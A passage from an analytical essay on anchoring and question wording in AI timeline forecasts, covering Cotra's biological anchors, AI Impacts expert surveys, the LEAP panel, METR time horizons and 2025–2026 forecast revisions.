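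The forecasters' written explanations suggest why their forecasts differed. According to one team's summary, people with low forecasts had started from the cost of current projects and applied "a modest multiplier". Those with high forecasts had worked backward from the budgets of technology companies and national projects such as Apollo. The first group adjusted from a starting value in the way Tversky and Kahneman described, and its forecasts were too low, as we would expect from people anchored on current costs. In the same tournament, some forecasters relied on an outdated Wikipedia article and predicted future computing prices higher than those already available.

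The comparison is not an experiment, and people who doubted that AI would grow quickly may have preferred the first method because it gave the answer they expected. The superforecasters also predicted retail prices for chips, whereas Cotra allowed for the discounts that big companies get. Still, the superforecasters' explanations are more direct evidence of anchoring than anything in Cotra's treatment of algorithms, because they describe both the starting number and the small adjustment.

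### Can a biological quantity date an invention?

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejects the whole method. In an imaginary debate with Moravec, he argues that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Moravec could plot only the first. Yudkowsky compares this to a joke law under which the IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to predict the date without knowing the IQ needed today.

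Yudkowsky also argues that the brain's computation is the wrong estimate of how much an AI would need. Neurons usually fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do a huge number of things at once. A computer can do billions of steps one after another, and some tasks take far less computation that way. He therefore thought that someone who really understood intelligence could build a mind with less computation than a brain uses, while someone who understood it poorly might need far more. The brain's figure is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to work out which one applies to us.

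Moravec's record supports the objection. By his earlier estimate, the supercomputers of 2004 had enough power for human-level AI, but nobody knew how to build it. The objection applies less to Cotra's calculation, which includes a rate of algorithmic progress to represent growing knowledge and spreads its estimate of the computing requirement over more than 20 powers of ten. The calculation also draws on engineering data about how existing networks learn. But its assumption that about ten times the brain's computing speed would be enough still comes from biology.

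Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, agreed with many of the criticisms. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he wrote that the calculation ignores factors that are almost certain to matter and describes a way of building AI that nobody is likely to follow. He valued it because it limits the range of reasonable dates. Cotra's figures imply that by 2060 developers could afford nearly any training run she thought might be necessary, and they would have had forty years to solve the other problems. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by then at about 50 percent, and found it hard to see how anyone could put it below 25 percent.

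This only partly answers Yudkowsky. Enough computation makes a very late date less likely, but it can't rule out an early one, because someone may find a way to build AI with less. Yet Karnofsky also limited the chance of an early date, writing that he had little sympathy for anyone who gave transformative AI more than a 50 percent chance by 2036. That limit relied on the same trends in algorithms that turned out to be too slow.

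Yudkowsky expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander writes that none had appeared by 2026 and that progress had mostly followed measurable trends in computation. But Yudkowsky had also reasoned that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first. He was therefore right to expect an earlier date than Cotra's, but mainly because existing methods improved faster than she had assumed.

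### How much depends on a few parameters

The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the biology hardly mattered, because Cotra had assumed that computing would keep getting cheaper for decades, and under that assumption there will eventually be enough computation for anything, even repeating evolution. Nostalgebraist also noted that little work had gone into the forecast of algorithmic progress. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, an early response, also notes that Cotra spent most of her time on the computation required and relatively little on the trends.

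Alexander replies that every forecast has background assumptions, and that working out what follows from them is still useful. He concedes the more general point that a complicated calculation can depend on one or two rough guesses. The guess that mattered most proved to be the one about algorithmic progress, which Nostalgebraist had mentioned almost in passing.

In the simplified example, a tenfold error in the computation required moves the date by less than two years at the assumed growth rate. An error in the growth rate affects every year of the forecast, so it moves the date more when computation has further to grow.

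Alexander goes too far in saying that the choice between horizon lengths hardly affects the result. The lowest and highest neural network estimates are seven powers of ten apart, or about 13 years at the assumed growth rate. As he also notes, the overall median is fairly stable because the low and high hypotheses roughly cancel out, but this depends on Cotra's weights, which she described as debatable and dependent on intuition.

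He also argues that Cotra's short-horizon hypothesis, which assumes a horizon of seconds, must be wrong because AI systems can already do tasks that take people hours. But the horizon in Cotra's formula concerns the experience a system learns from. Her hypothesis allowed for systems that learn mostly from short tasks and can then carry out longer ones, so success on long tasks doesn't count against it and may even support it.

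### Davidson's model and the 2025 check

In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a successor to Cotra's model that accounted for AI speeding up AI research. The model divides software and hardware research into many tasks and estimates how much more effective compute is needed to go from automating 20 percent of them to automating all of them. As AI takes over more tasks, research speeds up, which makes better AI possible sooner. According to Alexander, the change moved the median date from 2053 to 2043, while AI Futures Project gives 2040 for Davidson's chosen settings.

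The new model kept Cotra's method of estimating the computation required, and by Alexander's account it also used her slow rate of algorithmic progress. Its date was therefore not an independent check on hers, and the slow rate would have made both dates too late.

In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's assumptions with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and with its projections for the next few years. With those numbers in place of the originals, the model gives a date of about 2030. AI Futures Project reports a similar date, in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

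Crox's check is good evidence that the inputs caused much of the delay in the earlier forecasts, because he changed them without changing the model's structure. He could compare spending, prices and algorithms with what had happened, but the check can't confirm the new date because nobody can observe how much computation transformative AI requires until someone builds it. The new date also depends on recent growth continuing, and spending can't triple every year for long because the size of the economy limits it.

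Alexander finds it reassuring that 2030 matches what people in the field now expect. That agreement is weak support for the date, since many of them look at the same data from Epoch AI. It could also make errors harder to notice, because modelers have more reason to look for mistakes when a result surprises them than when it matches a date they already had in mind.

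## How the wording of a survey changes AI experts' dates

Instead of calculating a date, researchers can ask AI experts for one, but the answers depend heavily on how they word the question. The best evidence of this comes from surveys that AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023. It invited people who had recently published at leading AI conferences, and 352, 738 and 2,778 of them responded. For several questions, it randomly assigned respondents to different wordings. Random assignment makes the groups comparable, so a large difference between their answers must come from the wording.

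### Two ways of asking for the same forecast

Respondents estimated when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes two versions of the question. Half the respondents saw fixed years and gave the chance of HLMI within, for example, 10, 20 and 40 years. The other half saw fixed probabilities and gave the number of years until the chance reached 10, 50 and 90 percent. The two versions are logically equivalent, since someone who thinks HLMI has a 50 percent chance of arriving within 40 years can express that in either one.

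In all three surveys, people who saw fixed probabilities gave earlier dates than people who saw fixed years. In 2016, their times to HLMI were about 29 percent shorter, after adjusting for differences such as where respondents had studied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the 2023 survey, the fixed-probabilities group's combined forecast reached a 50 percent chance of HLMI after 17 years, compared with 34 years for the fixed-years group. AI Impacts doesn't know which wording is more accurate, so it gives them equal weight. Its 2023 headline date of 2047 therefore combines forecasts of about 2040 and 2057.

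A separate survey from 2019, which Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) report in *Forecasting AI Progress*, found times about 43 percent shorter with fixed probabilities. (The paper says 57 percent shorter, but that figure is a coefficient on a logarithmic scale. Since e^(−0.57) ≈ 0.57, the times were 57 percent as long.)

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the individual answers from 2023. The table shows the median respondent's answers on HLMI and on full automation of labor (FAOL), which is when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

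| Chance | HLMI, fixed probabilities | HLMI, fixed years | FAOL, fixed probabilities | FAOL, fixed years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 years | 10 years | 40 years | 50 years |
| 50% | 20 years | 40 years | 70 years | more than 50 years |

Anchoring could produce this pattern if people start from zero in both versions and adjust too little. Those asked for a number of years would then name too early a date, while those asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years would name too low a chance, which implies a later date. But asking when the chance will reach 90 percent also implies that HLMI is coming, whereas asking how likely it is within 40 years leaves that open. Zhang and colleagues called for research into why the effect occurs.

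The years printed in the question may matter too. The 2016 and 2019 surveys also asked about narrower milestones, such as an AI writing a best-selling novel. The printed years for these were 10, 20 and 50 years ahead in 2016, but 1, 5 and 10 years ahead in 2019. If people anchor on the years they see, the 2019 dates should be earlier, and they were for 13 of the 18 milestones. The date for the novel moved from 2059 to 2034. But among people who answered both surveys and saw no printed years either time, the predicted times became longer. This fits with the printed years having pulled the other dates earlier, but the evidence is weak because few people answered both surveys, Zhang and colleagues had made the milestones harder by requiring someone to achieve them publicly, and language models had improved between the surveys.

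### Every task or every occupation

In each survey, AI Impacts randomly chose some respondents to estimate the date of full automation of labor (FAOL) instead of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Occupations consist largely of tasks, so machines that can do every task (HLMI) should be able to do every occupation (FAOL), or nearly so. Yet in the combined 2023 forecast, HLMI had an even chance of arriving by 2047 and FAOL by 2116, 69 years later.

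The years printed in the questions can't be the main reason for the gap between HLMI and FAOL. Respondents given fixed probabilities saw no years, and their median times were still 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL. Where years were printed, they differed slightly because AI Impacts had mistakenly used 40 years for HLMI and 50 elsewhere.

The HLMI question, unlike the FAOL question, also told respondents to assume that no major disruption would interrupt science, but fear of disruption can't explain the gap by itself either. Among people who saw fixed years, the median chance they gave within 20 years was 30 percent for HLMI and 2 percent for FAOL. If disruption were the only difference, they would have to think that the chance of avoiding it for 20 years was at most 2/30, or about 7 percent. Medians from separate groups don't combine exactly, but it is hard to believe that AI researchers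 were nearly that pessimistic.

People who were asked about FAOL also answered more questions first. They estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Then they named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated, and finally gave a date for all occupations. Their earlier answers could have served as anchors, or thinking about difficult jobs could have changed their minds.

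Results from 2016 suggest that much of the gap already appeared when people considered a single job. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave a median of 30 years for HLMI but 109 years for automating the job of AI researcher. For those who had studied in North America, the medians were 74 and 124 years. A machine that does every task better than people would already be better at AI research, so these answers are inconsistent unless respondents thought an occupation involved more than its tasks. Anyone who has just said that AI researchers will be needed for another century must, to be consistent, give a date at least as late for all occupations, which is a logical constraint rather than anchoring.

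Based on their tests of the questions, Grace and colleagues suspect that some people thought of physical work only when they read about occupations. Others may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, rather than when the machines would be feasible. The gap is probably mainly due to respondents understanding the questions differently, but answering about individual occupations first may have added to it. AI Impacts could measure the effect of this order by asking a random half of respondents about all occupations before the individual ones.

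### How the dates moved between surveys

The table shows the combined forecasts, as Grace and colleagues give them.

| | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The even-chance date for HLMI hardly moved between 2016 and 2022. If respondents had habitually placed HLMI a fixed number of years ahead, the date would have moved to about 2067 by 2022. The stability looks more like anchoring on a published date, but it would also be reasonable if AI had progressed about as fast as respondents expected. The thirteen-year move in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, was too large for respondents strongly anchored on 2060. AI Impacts also invited authors from more conferences that year, but those from the two original conferences gave similar answers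 to everyone else.

These surveys mostly questioned different people, so they can't show how individuals revise their forecasts. The 2019 survey can, because Zhang and colleagues also wrote to all 352 people who had answered in 2016 and matched 49 people's answers across the two surveys. This group's combined date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076 in a little over three years. This fourteen-year shift fits neither a fixed date nor a fixed number of years away, but with so few people it was not statistically significant.

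People given fixed years changed their answers by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03), while those given fixed probabilities showed no detectable change (p = 0.86). The wording may therefore affect whether experts seem to have changed their minds, as well as the dates they give. Each person revised their answers only once, which is too few times for the revision test.

Researchers whom Zhang and colleagues first contacted in 2019 gave a date of 2060. Reanalyzing the 2016 answers with the same method gave 2058. The new group were asked about an easier target than the 2016 group, machines that do more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the typical worker. They might have been expected to give an earlier date, so either experts had become more cautious or they paid little attention to the definition.

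### Percentages and one-in-X odds

The largest known effect of wording on an AI forecast involves a probability, not a date. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (Bouchard, 2025) describes an experiment by the institute in which college graduates estimated the risk of human extinction from AI. The median was 5 percent when people answered in percent and 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples. The first estimate is 750,000 times the second.

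The experiment comes from Karger and colleagues' 2023 report on a forecasting tournament, which the institute introduced in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Hadshar's version of Cotra's calculation used forecasts from the same tournament. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey methods, the people who gave the low estimates had read the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. They received both the examples and the new format, so comparing the two groups can't show how much each contributed.

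The examples could have acted as anchors. But the median answer was 50 times lower than the odds for lightning, so rarer examples or the format must also have affected the answers. People who answer in percent tend to think in whole numbers, and the smallest one above zero is 1 percent, or 1 in 100. The "1 in X" format has no such limit. The examples may also have taught people what very small probabilities mean. If so, some of the change was an improvement.

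Separating the two effects would take four groups, with each format appearing both with and without the examples. Researchers could then also test whether the examples lower the estimates equally in both formats.

AI Impacts doubts that this result undermines its own surveys, in which researchers also gave a median of 5 percent for extinction or a similar disaster. It argues that someone who believes the risk is one in a million would round to 0 or 1 percent, not 5. It also points out that people who had thought a lot about the effects of very advanced AI gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. These points are reasonable but don't show which format gives better estimates. The choice of format also matters for dates, because people given fixed years answer in percent, and a small change in a low probability can move the implied date by decades.

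### The slow, moderate and rapid scenarios

A dispute in late 2025 was about descriptions of the future rather than numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* announced the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year project that repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. One of its first questions described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked panelists to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as "best matching" what had happened. On average, experts predicted 23 percent for rapid progress and 28 percent for slow, which leaves 49 percent for moderate.

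Even the slow scenario included substantial progress. In it, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could load a dishwasher in some homes. Bouchard objected that panelists had no option for a future in which AI barely improved, and thought the slowest scenario should have been one in which progress stalled or was only modest. If the slowest option already assumes a lot of progress, panelists may see that much progress as normal.

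Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, replied in a personal capacity that anyone who expected less progress could still choose "slow" as the best match, and that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Murphy added that more scenarios would have made a long question longer, and that other questions in the survey allowed for a wider range of outcomes. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a grant to the institute, argued that if the scenarios had strongly biased the panelists, their answers to this question should have been inconsistent with their answers to those other questions. Bouchard replied that nobody can measure the effect of a wording without trying another.

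Bouchard is right about that. Later progress in software makes the slow scenario look less ambitious than Bouchard thought, but a scenario can influence people whether or not it comes true. The number of options may also matter. Someone who doesn't know how to divide 100 percent among three scenarios might start from 33 percent each and adjust, which would be anchoring in the strict sense. Adding a "little or no progress" scenario for a random half of the panel would test both ideas. Murphy said the institute was already testing other framing effects within LEAP.

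The report also contained a separate error. It stated the 23 percent as the chance of rapid progress, although panelists had predicted a share of votes. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows why these differ. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23 percent chance. The expert thinks that 90 percent of the panel will choose "rapid" if it happens, and that 20 percent will choose it if it doesn't. The expert should then predict:

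0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

Under the same assumptions, an expert who predicts that 23 percent of the panel will choose "rapid" would give rapid progress only about a 4 percent chance, since 0.04 × 90% + 0.96 × 20% ≈ 23%. We therefore can't tell what the expert believes about AI from the vote share alone. At least one respondent admitted answering as if the question asked for a probability, so the published average probably mixes predicted vote shares with probabilities.

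The institute corrected the wording in its report and announcement, which now say that the average expert expects 23 percent of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger of the institute defended asking about the panel's future votes, arguing that researchers can score such predictions in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was rapid. He also said that the error had no large effect on the report's five main findings, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence. The blogger titotal accepted that the other findings were still valid, but suggested asking for the probability directly and adding questions that can be scored.

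### Testing for anchoring directly

In all these cases, the wording may have changed people's answers without anchoring them. None of these studies randomly gave AI forecasters an early or a late date before asking for their own.

Some respondents may have seen dates anyway. According to AI Impacts, the invitation to its 2023 survey linked to the abstract of the 2016 survey and to a page about the 2022 one. The abstract gives 45 years for HLMI and 120 years for the automation of all jobs, so anyone who followed the link saw two plausible expert estimates shortly before answering. Seeing them can't have created the gap between HLMI and FAOL, which first appeared in the 2016 answers, but it could have helped preserve it. AI Impacts discusses the links only as a possible influence on who took part.

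Readers of the 2023 survey are more likely to remember its HLMI date, 2047, than its FAOL date, 2116. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the survey and found seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. If later forecasters anchor on these dates, 2047 will influence them much more than 2116.

A small change to the fixed-years question would show whether the years it lists affect the answers. AI Impacts could show 10, 20 and 40 years to a random half of respondents, and 20, 40 and 80 years to the rest. Both groups would estimate the chance of HLMI within 20 and 40 years, so any consistent difference in those two answers would come from the third year shown, 10 or 80. AI Impacts could also measure bias alone by showing dates that respondents know are random, but random numbers have weak effects in the laboratory, so this would need a large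 sample.

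## Forecasts of AI progress checked in 2025 and 2026

Nobody can score a forecast of human-level AI yet, but many shorter-range forecasts of AI progress can now be checked. Most covered only one to three years, but they are still useful for studying anchoring because the organizers often recorded which figures the forecasters saw, and some forecasters explained their reasoning.

### The AI Digest survey

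Around the beginning of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to predict the state of AI at the end of the year, and 421 took part. Epoch AI later analyzed the answers. The last column of the table, calculated from the others, shows the median forecaster's predicted change as a percentage of the actual change. If people anchored on the starting values, these percentages should be below 100.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Share of change predicted |
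|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% or 177% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% or 96% |
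| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 44% |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | over 600% |

Two questions have a second starting value because OpenAI announced a much better model, o3, while the survey was open.

Five of the seven shares are below 100 percent, but two of those are so close to it that the forecasts were essentially right. Forecasters moved much too far from the starting value on public concern. Forecasters who explained their Cybench forecasts often expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores that might attract scrutiny. This belief was mistaken and would have produced a low forecast whatever the starting value.

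These forecasters were not typical, since half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. If optimism about AI had driven their answers, they should have overestimated revenue, but they underestimated it more than anything else they forecast.

### Why the revenue forecast was too low

The question asked for annualized revenue, which is the current rate of revenue scaled to a full year. The $4.7 billion starting value used OpenAI's figure from August 2024. By December, OpenAI and Anthropic together were at about $6.4 billion, so forecasters started from a number that was already too low. Many also expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold.

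The median forecast of $16 billion is 3.4 times the starting value. The result was 1.9 times the forecast, which splits into two factors:

30.4 / 16 = (6.4 / 4.7) × (4.75 / 3.4) ≈ 1.36 × 1.40

On this calculation, the outdated baseline and the low growth rate contributed about equally. For someone who assumed threefold growth, the growth-rate factor is 1.58, and for someone who assumed twofold growth it is 2.4, so the growth rate mattered more.

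How the error splits between the baseline and the growth rate also depends on whether forecasters noticed the baseline's date. Growth of 3.4 times over the sixteen months from August 2024 to December 2025 is about 2.5 times a year, within the range that many of them mentioned. Applying that rate to the December 2024 figure gives the same forecast, $6.4 billion × 2.5 = $16 billion. If forecasters did notice the date, the whole error came from the growth rate. The baseline therefore explains at most about half of the median forecaster's error, and possibly none.

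Epoch AI suggests that forecasters may have anchored on the outdated figure, but concludes that the unusually fast growth mattered more. Someone who trusts an outdated figure and applies a sensible growth rate to it has bad information rather than a bias. Forecasters could also have anchored on past growth by staying closer to it than the evidence justified, but nothing in their explanations shows that they did. They were too confident about revenue. Some gave ranges meant to contain the result 80 percent of the time, but only 58 percent of the revenue ranges did, compared with 87 percent for SWE-bench Verified.

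A similar problem affects a forecast that nobody can score yet. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18 percent of American work hours by 2030. The survey showed respondents a current value of 2 percent, taken from an early version of a study whose later version implies about 4.1 percent. The forecast is nine times the value respondents saw, but just over four times the corrected one. If respondents reached their forecast by multiplying the current value, the corrected value would have led them to forecast about 37 percent.

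### FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified

The FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right overall, but it combined early forecasts that were too low with later ones that were too high. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast before o3 was about 30 percent below the eventual result, and the median after o3 was about 10 percent above it, which puts the medians at roughly 28 and 45 percent. The best known score had risen by 22 points and the forecasts rose by about 16, a ratio of 0.74, which is twice the anchoring index for the wheel of fortune. But o3 gave forecasters real information about AI's ability in mathematics, so most of this increase was probably justified. The later forecasters overreacted slightly, perhaps because o3 scored higher in OpenAI's own test than in Epoch AI's.

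The SWE-bench Verified forecasts are harder to explain by anchoring on the starting value. Some forecasters still reasoned from 55 percent after o3 had reached 71.7 percent, which should have made their forecasts too low, but the median forecast was too high. Several argued that companies were working hard to improve on this test and that scores usually rise quickly to a ceiling of about 90 percent, so they may have anchored on the ceiling instead. One could therefore cite the same survey as evidence of anchoring on a low number or a high one, depending on which error one is trying to explain.

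### The 2022 tournament and a five-year forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute has scored some of the AI forecasts from its 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters expected training costs to grow slowly. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* summarizes the results, which show that both superforecasters and AI experts underestimated progress on three tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuaLITY (questions about long texts). Anchoring on 2022 scores would produce errors in this direction, but so would failing to foresee how much language models would improve. Because that improvement raised all three scores, the three underestimates amount to little more than one surprise.

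A more recent forecast proved wrong much sooner. In late 2025, the institute asked the experts on its LEAP panel about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted a best score of 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. However, a reader noted in a comment that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. With so few problems, a model solving two or three more than expected could make a forecast wrong by years.

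### Forecasts of METR's time horizon

METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can do. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR times skilled people on more than a hundred software tasks, tests an AI on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the human time. The 80 percent time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts 80 percent success. It measures how difficult a task is, not how long the AI works.

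Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, LEAP asked its panel for the longest 80 percent time horizon that any model would achieve by the end of the year. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which already exceeded the public's median year-end forecast.

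The experts' forecast implies that the time horizon would double about every 216 days:

log₂(3.4 / 1.5) ≈ 1.18 doublings in 255 days

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) gives a historical doubling time of about 210 days for METR's 50 percent horizon, but only 135 days for 2025. The 80 percent horizon had recently grown at a similar pace. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) puts it at 25 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025. Extending the 135-day trend from 1.5 hours would have given about 5.6 hours by the end of 2026. The experts' median therefore matches the long-run trend almost exactly and does not reflect the recent acceleration. Experts could have given that answer because they anchored on 1.5 hours or because they distrusted a trend based on a single year.

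By November, the best public models had 50 percent horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found a doubling time of about 3.6 months. GPT-5's 50 percent horizon was about 5.5 times its 80 percent horizon. If the same ratio holds for the newer models, 27 hours corresponds to an 80 percent horizon of about 5 hours. This conversion is rough because the task sets differ, but it suggests that the recent trend was a better guide than the long-run one.

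The measurements are uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that a plausible systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling times by less than 10 percent. An error of an hour or two in a forecast is therefore weak evidence about the forecaster, and an error in the doubling time is stronger evidence. There was also a good reason to expect slower growth. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

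The panel was more cautious about the longer term. Experts gave an even chance that an 80 percent horizon of eight hours would arrive by 2030, while superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037. If the horizon reached 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and kept doubling every 210 days, it would pass eight hours in September 2027. Either the experts expected a sharp slowdown or they answered the two questions without comparing them. An anchor of 1.5 hours can't explain the mismatch between their answers, because the panel saw it before both questions.

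Only LEAP panelists who answered after May 8 could have known about the 3-hour result. LEAP could compare their forecasts with the earlier ones to see how much the new figure mattered, although people who answer a survey late may differ in other ways.

### The Millennium Prize Problems

In 2025, LEAP asked experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. The median expert gave a 60 percent chance by 2040, while a quarter of the experts gave less than 30 percent and another quarter gave more than 81 percent. Bazir reports a figure of 20 percent for 2030.

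AI reached the milestone in 2026. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes a proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematical arguments. The next day, independent mathematicians confirmed that several checking programs accepted every step.

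A 20 percent chance over five years is a little over 4 percent a year if spread evenly. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in the 25 years since 2000, which is also 4 percent a year. The panel may have started from this base rate, or the match may be a coincidence. At a constant 4 percent a year, the chance by 2040 would be about 46 percent, so the experts' 60 percent allowed for only modest acceleration. The base rate was a poor reference point because it measured how fast people solved such problems without AI. One solved problem can't show that 20 percent was too low, since events with that probability happen one time in five. But two of the problems were solved within three months, which is much harder to explain as luck.

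The forecasting website Metaculus asked a stricter question, in which the AI must work independently and a peer-reviewed journal must publish the result. In August 2025, the median forecast for *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) was August 2035. By June 2026, three months before the Navier-Stokes solution, the median was December 2035, four months later than before, although AI had been improving quickly. This is weak evidence that anyone was anchored on an earlier answer, because there were only 17 or 18 forecasters and some may not have returned to the question.

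### LEAP's repeated question and its date for AGI

In spring 2026, LEAP repeated a question for the first time, asking its panel again about AI's impact on society by 2040. The scale runs up to 10, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's average hardly changed. Fifteen percent of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11 percent lowered it by more than one.

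The revision test will be possible once LEAP asks the question a third time. If forecasters give their previous answer an excess weight of 0.5, the next average revision should be about +0.10 for experts and +0.20 for superforecasters.

In the same survey, LEAP's panelists forecast when most of them would agree that AGI exists. LEAP defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90 percent of professionals on nearly all their non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance of this before 2100 and, if it happens, a median date of 2050. The corresponding date for superforecasters was 2047. These dates assume that it happens, so the date by which the overall chance reaches 50 percent is later. For the experts, that is when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 percent (0.5 / 0.8). Their conditional chance was 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent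 by 2065, which puts the date around 2057.

The 2050 date is 24 years away, within the usual range of 15 to 25 years, but the overall date of about 2057 is about 31 years away. LEAP had not asked this question before, so there is no earlier forecast to show whether the experts' expected wait for AGI was shrinking or staying about the same.

### Forecasters who moved their dates

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts more often than most. Its scenario *AI 2027* described AI automating all coding and then advancing to superintelligence during 2027. Evidence from 2025 pointed to slower progress. A chart from the project had the 80 percent time horizon reaching four hours by the end of that year, but GPT-5 reached only 25 minutes in August. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the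 scenario's pace, and they later raised the figure to 75 percent.

By the beginning of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, had a median forecast of late 2029 for the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April he moved it to mid-2028. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives several reasons, including new measurements and a shorter estimated doubling time. Kokotajlo had also cut the 80 percent time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. That cut reflected his judgment of what an Automated Coder requires rather than measured progress, and at one doubling every four months, it alone brings the date forward by about six months.

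The largest revision came in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues used this to calculate that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this at less than 4 percent. They now expect AI researchers that can replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo had given that an even chance of happening before 2029.

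This group was not anchored to its previous forecast. It may even have given the new number too much weight, since METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The scenario's date may still have influenced the return to 2027, but several simple extrapolations also gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, and the authors had been willing to abandon 2027 when progress was slow.

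The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also shortened his forecast considerably. Earlier in 2026, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he wrote that he expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of its progress in mathematics. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, remains more cautious. In a debate that Patel published on November 27, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation and about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that yields AI better than any human expert.

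| Forecast | Earlier answer | Later answer |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts: AI's impact by 2040 | 7.86 (summer 2025) | 8.06 (spring 2026) |
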